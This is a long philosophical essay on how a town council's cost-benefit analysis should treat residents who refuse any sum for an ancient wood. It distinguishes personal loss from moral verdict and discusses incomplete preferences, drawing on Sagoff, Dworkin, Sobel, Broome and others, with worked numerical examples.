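Some of the ten residents will keep saying that no amount would be enough, however long the council questions them. So far the council has taken this answer as information about how bad losing the wood would be for the resident. But a person who says that no sum could justify convicting an innocent man is saying what the court ought to do, not how upset she would be. A refusal to sell a wood could also be a statement about what ought to be done.

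Suppose three of the ten are called Hannah, Judith and Ellen, and all three would turn down $1 billion. Hannah has walked in the wood every morning for forty years and would grieve for it. Judith never goes there and wouldn't miss it, but she thinks it would be wrong to destroy something so old for a quicker drive. Ellen would grieve as much as Hannah, but she has asked the council to ignore her grief because she thinks it should consider ambulances and owls, not her feelings.

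Judith's answer is the hardest to classify. The council could count it as a preference like any other, treat it as a judgement and assess the reasons for it, or treat it as a preference but exclude it because it isn't about Judith's own good.

### Counting it like any other preference

The case for adding Judith's refusal to the sum goes like this:

1. A preference is whatever guides a person's choices between options.
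2. Judith's view of the wood guides her choices, since she would vote against the road and turn down money for it.
3. Adding up preferences treats people equally only if it includes whatever guides each person's choices.
4. So the council should include Judith's refusal.

Environmental economists have generally accepted something like this, partly because of an old argument about parks. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann (2001), in *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation*, recount that Milton Friedman opposed protecting national parks that couldn't cover their costs from visitors' fees. Other economists answered him by counting the value people place on a park's existence, whatever their motive. Many of these motives are moral. Mitchell and Carson, who worked on the Alaska survey, argued that people who choose on ethical grounds "obtain utility from satisfying internalised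 social norms". The economist Amartya Sen called such reasoning "definitional egoism", because it makes every choice self-interested by definition.

In *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics*, the philosopher Mark Sagoff (1994) rejects as dogma the idea that people always choose what they expect to benefit them. In one of his examples, a man eats his mother-in-law's turnip stew when there is spinach lasagne in the fridge. He may like turnips, or he may want to please her, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

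The argument for counting Judith's refusal doesn't assume egoism, though. Its first premise is only that preferences guide choices, not that they serve the chooser. The economist Raymond Kopp, whose reply to Sagoff appears in Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, thinks the real disagreement is about paternalism. Economists and philosophers could agree on a list of things that make a life go well, he says, but they disagree about how to weight them. Economists want to leave the weighting to the person whose life it is. If the council discards Judith's answer because of her motive, it denies her a say on a question it has put to everyone else.

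The main objection is that a disposition to vote against something doesn't have a strength that anyone can add up. Judith's votes show that she ranks keeping the wood above building the road, but they don't show by how much, which the council also needs to know. In Hannah's case the council at least has something to estimate, because her mornings would be worse, whereas Judith's would be the same.

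Surveys suggest that the sums people say they would pay for moral reasons often don't measure an amount of anything. In one survey that Hart and Latacz-Lohmann discuss, residents of Atlanta said they would pay about the same to cover ponds of waste oil however many migratory birds they were told this would save. Other researchers repeated the survey and looked into people's reasoning. Most commonly, people thought that something should be done, then tried to work out a suitable contribution. They seem to have cared about stopping a negligent act rather than about having a certain number of birds.

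An economist could reply that moral concern has a regular effect on the sums of money people state. In an experiment with small pine trees, some people said what they would pay for a tree and others what they would accept to give one up. When the researchers had said they would destroy any tree they kept, both figures were higher and the gap between them was wider. So people's objection to killing a tree had something like a strength.

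But those extra dollars show how much of their own money people would give up to prevent the killing or avoid having a part in it. They don't show that the killing would make anyone worse off by that amount. They also give us no way to count someone who refuses every sum, perhaps because she thinks taking the money would make her an accomplice.

Counting a moral view as one more preference can also be unfair to the person who holds it. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, discusses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Iago wants a whole cake. Desdemona would enjoy all of it too, but she thinks an equal split would be fair, so she says she prefers half. An arbitrator who splits the difference between their stated preferences gives Iago three-quarters. If Desdemona thinks this method is fair, she now prefers that he get three-quarters. A second calculation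 then gives him seven-eighths, a third gives him fifteen-sixteenths, and her share keeps shrinking toward nothing.

Sobel thinks Desdemona misunderstood the question. She said which outcome she thought best, when the arbitrator needed to know what to count on her side. The same misunderstanding can arise when friends choose a film, because "I'd like us to see this one" might mean that the group ought to see it, all things considered, or might only be the speaker's vote. Judith may likewise have told the council which outcome she thinks is right, when the sum required a figure for how much worse off the road would make her.

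### Judging it by its reasons

Sagoff thinks the council shouldn't seek a figure from Judith. His best-known essay on the subject, *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), begins with a conference in Lewiston, New York, near a site where the government had buried radioactive waste. Doctors had found leukaemia among local children, and parents were terrified. Officials told them that smokers take greater risks. One speaker suggested that if the townspeople knew the facts and chose in a free market, they would choose to live near the waste. The parents were unimpressed because they wanted to know whether anyone had the right to ask this sacrifice of them.

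Sagoff explains such clashes by distinguishing people's role as consumers, in which they try to get what they want for themselves, from their role as citizens, in which they try to achieve what they think is right or best for the community. He admits that his own roles conflict. He once saved $50 by having some tickets fixed, and then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He also supports the Endangered Species Act, although he has "no earthly use" for the Colorado squawfish.

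On this view, Judith was speaking as a citizen:

1. "It would be wrong to fell the wood" is a claim about what the town should do, and it can be correct or mistaken.
2. The way to assess such a claim is to examine the reasons for and against it.
3. How much money people would pay or refuse isn't one of those reasons.
4. So the council should answer Judith's claim instead of adding it up.

Sagoff supports the third premise with an example from arithmetic. Three isn't the square root of six, however much people would pay for it to be. He also points out that economists exempt themselves from their own method. They give reasons for their belief that public policy should be efficient, and nobody asks how much they would pay for it to be true.

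Two other philosophers developed similar views in 1993. In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, Elizabeth Anderson argued that goods differ in how people should value them, not only in how much. A tool is for use, but higher goods call for attitudes such as respect, love or admiration, and someone who prices them as if they were for use values them in the wrong way. Her view resembles Raz's constitutive incommensurability, but she drew the political conclusion that people need democratic institutions in which to express such attitudes together. In *Ecology, Policy and Politics*, John O'Neill complained that cost-benefit analysis takes account of the strength of people's preferences but not the strength of their reasons.

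The council can still take money into account on this view. Sagoff accepts finding the cheapest way to reach a goal and letting markets decide how many yo-yos to make. He also thinks it foolish to pursue a perfectly safe or natural world however much it costs. One of his examples is the workplace safety law that the US Congress passed in 1970, which put workers' health first, limited only by what was feasible. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a regulator could restrict cotton dust in textile mills under this law without showing that the benefits exceeded the costs, because Congress had already decided how to balance them.

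In *Values, preferences, and the citizen-consumer distinction in cost-benefit analysis*, Orr (2007) makes two objections that bear directly on Judith: critics like Sagoff give no criterion for telling values from preferences, and they overlook the many ways people express values, including with money. The people in St Heliers Bay who wanted to give to a fighting fund for Rangitoto were surely expressing a value. Orr also denies that impartial decisions require people to state values instead of preferences, or that anyone who uses cost-benefit analysis must be a utilitarian.

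Economists have tried to build the citizen's point of view into the figures. *Citizen Preferences and BCA* describes a model in which people state their willingness to pay from behind a veil of ignorance, imagining that they don't know which member of society they will be. Their answers then include their concern for others and for how benefits are shared, and the analyst gives everyone's preferences equal weight. The model may suit citizens who can name a sum from that position, but Judith would presumably still refuse to name one.

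Orr's demand for a criterion is harder to meet if moral judgements are really just preferences. Many economists suspect that they are, because it is hard to see what in the world could make a claim about value true. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, shares this suspicion but denies that it supports measuring value by preferences. His argument relies on the difference between expressing an attitude and reporting one. Someone who says "snow is white" expresses a belief but is talking about snow, while someone who says "I believe that snow is white" reports that belief and is talking about themselves.

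Suppose Judith says that felling the wood would be wrong, and a neighbour says it wouldn't be. If each were only reporting a preference, both could be right, yet they seem to disagree. Lenman concludes that moral claims express attitudes without being about them. A person can also see that her own preferences don't settle what is right, since coming to want something monstrous wouldn't make it acceptable. So even if Judith's judgement is ultimately an attitude, it doesn't follow that the value of the wood depends on how strongly people prefer it.

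Lenman argues that the council can't justify adding up all moral views as preferences by saying it has to stay neutral between them, because utilitarianism is itself one of the views that citizens disagree about. He accepts cost-benefit analysis as one source of information, and thinks citizens should debate when to use it. He quotes the philosopher Donald Hubin's suggestion that people may be willing to pay to live in a society that doesn't settle certain issues by cost-benefit analysis. If so, a cost-benefit analysis could itself count against using the method on those issues.

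Lenman's distinction also suggests the criterion that Orr says is missing: the council can ask what a refusal is about. Hannah's reason, "I would miss it", is about her, and it would disappear if she stopped caring about the wood. Judith's claim is about the wood and the town, so she could lose all interest in trees and still think that felling them was wrong.

The criterion is much harder to apply to sums of money. Some researchers have tried to split survey bids into a moral part and a self-interested part, but others doubt that anyone can. One of the twenty objectors may have said $150 partly because she likes the birdsong and partly on principle, without knowing the proportions herself. The council would do better to ask about her reasons before asking for a figure.

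People may assess Judith's argument carefully and still disagree about it. The town then needs a procedure for deciding, but a procedure such as a vote counts each judgement once, regardless of its strength.

### Leaving out preferences about other people

Some utilitarians agree that Judith has a preference but would not count it. Their argument starts from the reason for adding up preferences in the first place:

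1. Adding up preferences is fair because it gives everyone's interests equal weight.
2. If the sum includes preferences about what other people should have or how they should live, then a person's chances depend partly on whether others like or approve of her.
3. So including those preferences defeats the equality that made the sum fair.
4. Judith's refusal is such a preference, because it concerns what the town does and not her own good.
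5. So the council should leave it out.

The best-known version of this distinction comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who separated personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant may favour a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that utilitarians should ignore external preferences, and that counting them was "a form of double counting".

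Sympathy gives the clearest case of double counting. Suppose the council puts the loss to each of the ten refusers at $300, making the total +$1,000. Then ten of the seventy supporters, who would each gain $100 from the road, feel so sorry for their neighbours that they report a gain of zero. The total falls to zero, although the road would do as much for everyone as before. The council now counts the refusers' losses twice, once in their own entries and again in their neighbours'.

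The legal scholar H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences would be undercounting, since it ignores something people care about. Howard Chang argues in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) that the charge of double counting begs the question, because it only sounds right to someone who already thinks such preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

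His stronger argument is about prejudice. Bernard Williams imagined a majority who find the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Suppose removing the minority would cause suffering S and give each prejudiced person a gain of p. Removal then increases total utility once the majority is larger than S/p. Discounting prejudiced preferences to a fraction w of their strength only raises the threshold to S/(wp). Only a weight of zero rules out removal for a majority of any size.

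Other writers have drawn the boundary in different places. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, at first excluded only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. He later excluded all external preferences, including kind ones. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls such filtering "laundering preferences". He argues that it is consistent with respecting what people want, because the decision to add up preferences itself limits which of them can count. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner think the purpose of cost-benefit analysis is to track well-being, so it should disregard preferences that have nothing to do with the holder's own welfare. Disregarding them could remove much of the $3 billion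 from the Alaska survey.

Dworkin's category doesn't fit Judith perfectly, because she isn't thinking about who gets what. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003), has one that fits better. He sorts goals by whether they depend on what other people want and whether they concern other people's voluntary behaviour. In the town, the four kinds might look like this:

| Kind of goal | Example |
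|---|---|
| Self-interested | "I want to go on walking in the wood." |
| Altruistic | "I want Hannah to keep her walks, because she loves them." |
| Moral | "I want people to support whichever plan best meets everyone's goals." |
| Moralistic | "I want people to leave the wood alone, whatever their own goals are." |

Baron thinks that protected values are often moralistic. Everyone benefits from other people's altruistic and moral goals, he argues, but people benefit from others' moralistic goals only when they agree with those goals. So people choosing moral rules from scratch would have no reason to encourage moralistic goals. This is a reason to persuade Judith to change her mind, but not necessarily a reason for the council to ignore her in the meantime.

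The most serious objection to all these filters is that they remove too much. A filter that excludes contempt for black students as an external preference also excludes a white applicant's wish that the school admit black students. Howard Chang points out that Dworkin's reasoning would require utilitarians to ignore every preference that comes from a rival moral theory, including John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice. It would even exclude some preferences people have about their own lives. If environmentalists enjoy recycling only because of their convictions, the planner would have to ignore that enjoyment and might try to make them recycle less. Chang therefore proposes counting moral views when they shape how a person wants to live, but not when they concern how others should live.

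A defender of the filter can reply that injustice still affects the sum, because the black students' own interest in attending the school counts in full and doesn't depend on anyone else's sympathy. This is a good reply when the wrong has a victim. If Judith is worried about owls, a utilitarian can add the owls' suffering directly. But if she thinks an ancient wood matters in itself, apart from its effects on any person or animal, nothing else the council counts will represent her claim, so the filter excludes it without showing that it's wrong.

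Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, looks for a position between counting suspect preferences fully and ignoring them. By "unauthorized" welfare he means satisfaction from a source that a moral theory's own standard rules out, such as malice or meddling. One of his examples shows why ignoring it can be a mistake. Robert can play disco or opera for Maria:

| Option | Authorized welfare: Robert, Maria | All welfare: Robert, Maria |
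|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Opera | 60, 0 | 120, 70 |

Maria dislikes the sound of opera but has a meddlesome wish for Robert to listen to it, and Robert enjoys her discomfort. If only authorized welfare counts, disco wins 120 to 60, even though both would be better off with opera.

Vallentyne's solution is to first find the options that would be best if only authorized welfare counted. He then allows any option that, compared with at least one of these, leaves nobody worse off. Among the allowed options, he picks the one with the most total welfare, counting every kind. In the example, that option is opera.

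Suppose a theory treated Judith's satisfaction at saving trees as unauthorized, and authorized welfare alone favoured the road. Her satisfaction couldn't justify saving the wood, because that would cost each supporter $100. But if two routes were equally good for everyone else, the council should take the one that spares more oaks. If that route cost each supporter even $1 more, the rule would forbid it, however many people shared Judith's view. Vallentyne admits that such results can seem implausible, but replies that compensation is nearly always possible, so people who want the longer route could pay the supporters the extra $70.

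### How each view treats the three residents

The three views agree about Hannah, more or less, and disagree about the other two.

| Resident | Count it like any other preference | Judge it by its reasons | Count only the holder's own good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah, who would grieve | Her loss goes into the sum. | Her loss is one reason against the road. | Her loss goes into the sum. |
| Judith, who thinks felling is wrong | Her refusal goes into the sum, if anyone can find its strength. | The town considers her argument. | Nothing goes into the sum. |
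| Ellen, who wants her grief ignored | Her grief and her request conflict. | Her request is an argument about how to decide. | Her grief goes into the sum against her wishes. |

Ellen's grief isn't unauthorized in Vallentyne's sense. It comes from her love of the wood, which no plausible theory would rule out, and only Ellen objects to counting it.

Sobel imagines a waiter who hears a customer order salad, asks what she would eat if health didn't matter, and brings her the ice cream she mentions. The waiter can say he gave her something she wanted, but she never agreed that he should act on that preference. A council does much the same if it counts Ellen's grief after she has asked it not to.

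Sobel proposes an "autonomy principle." When a moral calculation gives weight to a person, she should decide which of her concerns receive that weight, knowing how the calculation will combine them with other people's. She can leave out some concerns, but she can't decide how much weight she gets, since some people would then demand enough to dictate the result.

This seems the right way to treat Ellen, as long as she understands the procedure. But she may have assumed that everyone's feelings would be left out. If the council is going to count Hannah's grief, it should tell Ellen so and let her reconsider.

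The principle also helps Judith, up to a point. Sobel observes that a person might rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest than get an important boost to her career, without thinking that the forest would do her more good. He would let her use her weight to support the forest, so Judith could use hers to support the wood. But Judith would have only an ordinary person's weight, and her refusal to name a sum couldn't increase it, let alone make it infinite.

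### The loss and the verdict

The council can handle these disagreements more easily if it separates two things a refuser can convey by saying "no amount would be enough." One is her loss, which is how much worse her own life would go without the wood. The other is her verdict, which is what she thinks the town should do.

A person's moral judgement of a policy can be independent of how much she would lose by it. Judith is firmly against the road, though she would lose almost nothing if it were built. Hannah might say that nothing could make up to her for losing the wood, and still vote for the road so that ambulances could reach her neighbours sooner. A council that counted her refusal as a vote against the road would be wrong about her judgement. If it took her vote as a sign that she didn't mind losing the wood, it would underestimate her loss.

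If the road would make someone's life worse, that loss belongs in the sum even if the person can't put a price on it. The loss may be large, but refusing every payment doesn't make it infinite, for the reason Aldred gave. Judith's moral judgement may be well or badly supported, and she may hold it with more or less confidence, but neither measures how much the road would harm her.

Verdicts can cause losses, however. Judith might lie awake for weeks after the felling, distressed by what the town had done. Williams suggested that utilitarians could disregard any pain that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. That is plausible for a bigot's discomfort, which comes from denying other people's equal standing. Judith's distress doesn't come from denying anyone's equal standing, so the council has no similar reason to ignore it. The council should count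 her distress, but not the wrong she believes the town did.

The council could ask a resident two questions to find out whether their refusal is a preference or a moral judgement. The first, "If the town builds the road, how will your life be different?", asks what they would lose. The second, "If you were moving abroad next month, would you still think the town shouldn't build it?", tests whether they would object even if the road didn't affect them.

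Suppose the answers show that six of the ten are like Hannah, three are like Judith, and Ellen still wants her grief left out. If the council judges that Hannah's kind of loss is as bad as losing $300, and Judith's kind of distress is as bad as losing $20, the ten lower the total by $1,860. The road's total is then +$2,140, compared with +$1,000 when every refusal counted as a $300 loss.

That total is an estimate of how the road would affect people's lives, and it doesn't show whether Judith's argument is right. If she is right that the town shouldn't destroy an ancient wood for a benefit of this sort, the council should keep the wood even though the total is positive. Her turning down $1 billion doesn't make her argument any more correct.

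The council would have to ask the same questions of the people who named a price. One of the seventy supporters might not own a car and might have put down $100 because he thinks the town owes its sick residents a faster ambulance. His $100 would then be a moral judgement too, and those residents have already entered what the ambulance is worth to them on their own lines of the sheet.

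## Treating a refusal as a gap in a person's ranking

The council was guessing when it put $300 next to each refuser's name. None of the ten had given that figure, and some may not have one. Suppose that all ten, when asked again, say they can't compare the wood with a large sum of money. Each definitely prefers the wood to the road and $200. If she is offered the road and more than $200, she can't say which she prefers, and a slightly better offer doesn't help her decide.

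The council could record that and leave the rest of her ranking blank. This means giving up the assumption of completeness. The council can still add up preferences without it, but the sum sometimes gives no answer.

### A set of utility functions

An analyst normally represents a resident with one utility function, but can allow for gaps in her ranking by using a set of functions instead. The resident prefers the wood only if every function in the set ranks it higher. If some rank it higher and others rank it lower, she has no preference.

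For the ten residents, the functions need to differ only in the rate at which they exchange the wood for money. Let M be the money a resident receives, and let W be 1 if the wood survives and 0 if it doesn't. Her set then contains

u = M + kW, for every k from 200 upwards.

If someone offers her $150 for the wood, every function ranks the wood higher, so she refuses. If the offer is $1,000, the functions with k below 1,000 rank the money higher and those with k above 1,000 rank the wood higher. Their rankings also differ at $1,010, which is why she passes the small-improvement test.

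Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give the general formula, which also covers gambles. A person with the set of utility functions U finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q if and only if

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x under gamble p, so each side is an average utility. Other economists had already proved that preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet the usual conditions of expected utility theory apart from completeness. A person with gaps in her ranking can therefore be consistent. The conditions still include continuity, however, which matters for residents who say "never".

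Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to whole societies in 1970. Nobody knows exactly how any pleasure Nero took in watching Rome burn compares with another Roman's suffering, but it would need an absurdly large weight for the fire to have increased Romans' total welfare. Sen proposed considering a range of weights and calling one outcome better only if its total is higher for every weight in the range. The result is a partial ordering, a consistent ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked.

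### The road with ranges

The road's $4,000 lead disappears once the ten lose more than $400 each on average, so the council doesn't need anyone to name a price if it knows whether the average loss is above or below $400.

| Loss to each of the ten | Total for the road | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to $350 | +$2,000 to +$500 | Build |
| $200 to $600 | +$2,000 to −$2,000 | Neither wins |
| At least $200, no upper limit | +$2,000 down without limit | Neither wins |
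| At least $500, no upper limit | −$1,000 down without limit | Keep the wood |

The method's main attraction is clear in the first and last rows, where the council reaches a decision without inventing a price for people who have none. In the first row the ten lose, even though they never named a sum, because their neighbours' gains are greater at every rate the ten consider reasonable.

The third row is the council's actual position, and it would be the same if only one of the ten had a range with no upper limit. If the other nine settled on $200 each, the total would still run from +$2,000 down without limit. Making the road worth $1 million to each supporter would raise the top of that range but wouldn't give it a bottom, so a gap in one resident's ranking creates a gap in the town's. This is less extreme than entering her loss as infinite, which would have made the wood win outright.

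### The default decides

Sen liked the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two haystacks. The ass should have picked either one, since both were better than starving. The council has no third option like starving, because adjourning without a decision keeps the wood and so amounts to choosing it.

If the council leaves things as they are unless the road is better at every rate, a single resident with an open-ended range can block the road. If it instead builds the road unless keeping the wood is better at every rate, the road goes ahead, and the council ignores any loss to the ten above $200 each. Either rule in effect fills the gap with a number, since the first uses the top of each resident's range and the second uses the bottom.

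Nothing the residents said supports one rule over the other. The status quo may also be an accident of timing. If last year's council had signed a contract and felling would start on Monday unless someone cancelled it, leaving things as they are would mean building the road, and the same ten gaps would favour the road instead of the wood.

A better argument for keeping the wood is that the town can build the road next year but can't replace an ancient wood. That isn't decisive either, since a patient who dies in a delayed ambulance can't be replaced. It is also an argument about the two options, so the council could have used it even if everyone had named a price.

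### What the theorems establish

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities when everyone's preferences are complete. Danan and colleagues allow gaps both in individuals' rankings and in the planner's, so the planner also has a set of utility functions. They assume that if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the planner does too. Given a technical condition, every function in the planner's set must then have the form

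u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + a constant,

where each u comes from a different person's set and no weight θ is negative. The planner still has to add up, but may do it in several ways at once.

The theorem barely limits how many of those ways the planner can discard. Danan and colleagues point out that the planner's ranking can be complete even if everyone else's has gaps. A council that picked $250 from each refuser's range would satisfy their condition and build the road, because the total would be +$1,500. If it picked $450 instead, it would still satisfy the condition but would keep the wood, because the total would be −$500.

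*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* adds a condition called Pareto*, which makes gaps harder to discard. If nobody thinks one option is at least as good as another, the planner mustn't think so either. Suppose the council plans to build the road, charge each of the seventy supporters $90 and pay each of the twenty objectors $160. That leaves $3,100, or $310 for each of the other ten, who can't compare that sum with the wood. The supporters and objectors would each be $10 better off.

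The ordinary condition doesn't apply, because the ten don't agree that the plan is better. But nobody thinks that keeping the wood is at least as good as the plan, so under Pareto* the council mustn't think so either. A council that had settled on $450 would break this rule, because it would calculate that the ten lose $140 each, or $1,400 in all, which outweighs the others' gain of $900. Any other single figure would also break the rule for some plan, as long as the council gives the ten's losses any weight.

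Pareto* requires that, for every way of picking one utility function from each person, the planner's set contain some weighted sum of the functions picked. But some of the weights can be zero, so a council could satisfy both conditions while ignoring the ten.

McCarthy and colleagues discuss a condition that would stop a council that accepted it from giving a resident zero weight just because her ranking has a gap. Under this condition, if one person can't compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, then society can't compare them either. This is hard to dispute, because nobody else's preferences could settle the matter.

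Uncertainty about facts makes agreement harder still. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows each person to have a range of beliefs about how likely something is. Under the ordinary condition, society can then use only beliefs that fall within the range of everyone whose preferences it gives weight to. If one resident puts the chance of the owls leaving at 10% to 30% and another at 60% to 80%, no estimate falls within both ranges.

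### Methods with an "incomparable" verdict

Some methods for comparing projects on several criteria show gaps in a ranking. The best known is ELECTRE, which the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. It belongs to a family called outranking methods, which compare options in pairs instead of giving each one a total score.

To find out whether option A is at least as good as option B, the analyst applies two tests:

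1. The criteria on which A does at least as well as B must carry enough of the total weight, such as 60%.
2. B must not beat A on any criterion by more than a fixed margin, called the veto threshold.

The analyst then swaps A and B and repeats the tests. If only A passes both, A outranks B. If each option passes both, the person is indifferent between them. If neither option passes both, they are incomparable.

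The council could apply this to the road and add a third option that goes round the wood. In this example, each option has a score out of ten on each criterion, and the veto threshold is six points.

| Criterion | Weight | Road through the wood | No road | Road round the wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey times | 40% | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Ambulance access | 30% | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Woodland | 30% | 0 | 10 | 8 |

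The road through the wood does better than no road on criteria that carry 70% of the weight, but it loses by ten points on woodland, so it fails the second test. The option of no road fails the first test because it does better on criteria that carry only 30% of the weight. The two options are therefore incomparable. A weighted average would have put the road ahead, 6.0 to 5.4, and hidden this conflict.

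The road round the wood outranks both other options. Compared with the road through the wood, it scores the same on ambulance access and higher on woodland, two criteria that together carry 60% of the weight, and only two points lower on journey times. Two options can therefore be incomparable with each other and both be worse than a third, so a council that gets an "incomparable" verdict has good reason to look for a third option.

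A veto in ELECTRE is weaker than a refuser's veto over the road, because it stops one option from outranking another without making the other win. Its effect also depends heavily on the threshold the analyst sets. If the council raised that threshold from six points to ten, the road through the wood would outrank having no road. The method can also produce cycles, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A.

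Gaps in an ELECTRE ranking come from conflicts between criteria, so the method could rate the two options as incomparable even if every resident had a complete ranking. The result therefore isn't evidence that any resident is unable to compare them.

### Whether a gap can count as a tie

Gaps would cause little trouble if the council could treat them as ties and toss a coin. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, thinks this is reasonable when the choice is isolated, meaning unconnected to any other. People often say that it matters which of two incomparable options you choose, but not which of two equal ones. Broome replies that this is true by definition, because saying that a choice doesn't matter at all just means that the options are equally good. He sees no other difference in how a person should choose in the two cases.

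Aldred agrees that a choice between equally good options doesn't matter. But he denies that if a choice doesn't matter, the options are equally good by definition, because many trivial choices don't matter even though one option is slightly better. If "it matters" means more than "the options aren't equal", then a choice between incomparable options could matter in a way that a choice between equal ones does not.

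An example in Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* supports Aldred. A health service can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients with a disease. Half of the 1,000 have a serious form and would each gain one quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by health. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two QALYs. The first group needs treatment more, and the second would benefit more. Boot argues that need and benefit have no determinate weights, and that calling the two policies roughly equal hides this. Whichever group the service treats, it can't fully justify its decision to the other. Tossing a coin might be fair, but it wouldn't show that the two groups' claims were equal.

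Even if Broome is right about isolated choices, a cost-benefit analysis isn't an isolated choice. If the council treats the wood as equal to the road plus $400, it sets the resident's price for the wood at $400. But she can't rank the wood against the road plus $20,000 either, so by the same reasoning her price is also $20,000. Treating every gap as a tie would give her an unlimited number of prices.

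Aldred shows how ties can also hide people's preferences. Suppose a resident finds a copse roughly equal in value to a proposed road, so she would pay nothing to save the copse. The planners then propose a railway instead, which she prefers to the road. If she finds the railway roughly equal to the copse too, she would still pay nothing. The survey records zero both times, so it doesn't show that she prefers the railway to the road.

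The council could instead use one end of each resident's range, such as the smallest sum that would definitely leave her better off than keeping the wood. Aldred endorses Adler's objection that some people's ranges are wider than others'. If one person's gain exactly balanced another's loss, the total could still come out negative just because the loser had a wider range. The council would also be no less justified in using the other end, the largest sum that would definitely leave a resident worse off. The ten residents' ranges have no upper limit, so for them the smallest sum doesn't exist.

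Aldred also doubts that the council could put Broome's advice into practice. If residents say they can't compare two options and the council records that they find them equal, it is patronising them. The council also can't rely on residents to report a tie themselves, because they may not realise that two options are incomparable, and may assume that things so different in kind must also differ greatly in value.

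### Several choices in a row

A council that treats each gap separately can also make a series of reasonable decisions that together have a bad result. Suppose a developer offers to build the road and pay each of the ten $500. The council can't rank this offer against keeping the wood, so it keeps the wood. A year later the developer offers $400 each. The council still can't rank the options, but this time it accepts. Each decision seems defensible, but the wood is gone and each of the ten has $100 less than if the council had accepted the first offer.

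Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, discusses a similar puzzle about a student in wartime France, adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre. The student can stay with his mother, who needs him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. He turns down a fairly safe passage and the next day accepts a more dangerous one. Broome thinks vagueness best explains his mistake. On any precise definition of "better", the student should either have taken the first passage or refused the second, so he has definitely made a mistake, even if nothing settles which decision it was. If instead it is definitely true that neither passage is better or worse than staying, Broome finds that the student may have done nothing wrong and still ended up worse off.

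In *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, Herlitz (2025) calls such losses "value leakage". An agency that passes up an option $10 cheaper in each of a thousand decisions wastes $10,000. Herlitz considers two ways for health services to handle benefits they can't rank and finds problems with both.

One approach is to keep different benefits separate. Suppose one treatment extends life by ten years and improves its quality by the equivalent of 1.6 years, while another extends life by eight years and improves its quality by the equivalent of four. The second provides more quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), 12 compared with 11.6. If a health service keeps the two figures separate, it ranks neither treatment above the other. It can still reject a third treatment that improves quality as much as the second but extends life by only seven years.

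Treating a refusal as a gap avoids a false ranking but allows value leakage. It also leaves more options on the list, so other influences can decide between them. Herlitz warns that prejudice may be one such influence, though officials who see no clear winner might also remember why fair procedures matter.

The second way is to use a single scale anyway, one that agrees with every clear comparison, such as that paraplegia is worse than a headache. Applying the same scale every time prevents leakage. But many scales agree with all the clear comparisons and disagree about the rest, and Herlitz sees no reason to prefer any one of them. Better surveys can reduce ordinary measurement errors, but any single scale will still rank things that have no ranking.

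Which problem is worse probably depends on how many decisions there are. A health service that chooses between hundreds of treatments could lose a lot through leakage, and a fixed scale would at least make its decisions consistent. The town has one wood and can remember what it turned down last year. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* suggests combining criteria with procedures, using the decision process as a tiebreaker between options that the criteria leave unranked.

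### Why "never" isn't a gap

Ranges suit a resident who says "I can't compare them", because they leave open only the comparisons she can't make. They misdescribe a resident like Hannah, who would turn down $1 billion. If the council gives her the set that starts at $200 and has no upper limit, some functions in it favour the billion dollars and others favour the wood. The council would then conclude that she has no preference, even though she firmly prefers the wood.

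The error can change the council's decision. Suppose it proposes to build the road, charge each supporter $100, pay each of the twenty objectors $150, and divide the remaining $4,000 equally among the other ten people, who get $400 each. The supporters and objectors, ninety people in all, would be as well off as before. If the ten can't compare $400 with the wood, the Pareto standard favors neither option. But if all ten mean "never", the plan leaves them worse off by their own account and nobody better off, so the council should reject it by the Pareto standard alone.

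Starting the range at a higher figure wouldn't help, since any offer above that figure would again make Hannah seem undecided. A different choice of functions couldn't represent strict lexical priority either, because the formula that Danan and colleagues use still assumes continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one good can have this kind of priority, which James Griffin called "trumping", over another even if both are perfectly measurable.

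One person can have both kinds of attitude. McCarthy and colleagues describe someone who can't rank a unit of fame against a unit of love but prefers two units of either to one unit of the other. She uses money only to break ties. For her, the exchange rate between fame and love ranges from one half to two, while no amount of money makes up for losing any of either. A resident might likewise be unable to choose between the wood and a new hospital, but be certain she wouldn't give up either for money.

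The council can still use a range when someone says "never", as long as it is clear about whose uncertainty the range describes. Danan and colleagues note that people may have complete preferences that an observer knows only in part. The council knows that Hannah would refuse any payment, but not how bad her loss would be compared with a neighbour's longer drive. It might estimate that losing the wood would be as bad for her as losing between $200 and $600 would be for the neighbour. It could narrow that range by learning more about her life and what forty years of morning walks have meant to her. But if a resident can't herself compare the wood with money, learning more about her may not narrow her range.

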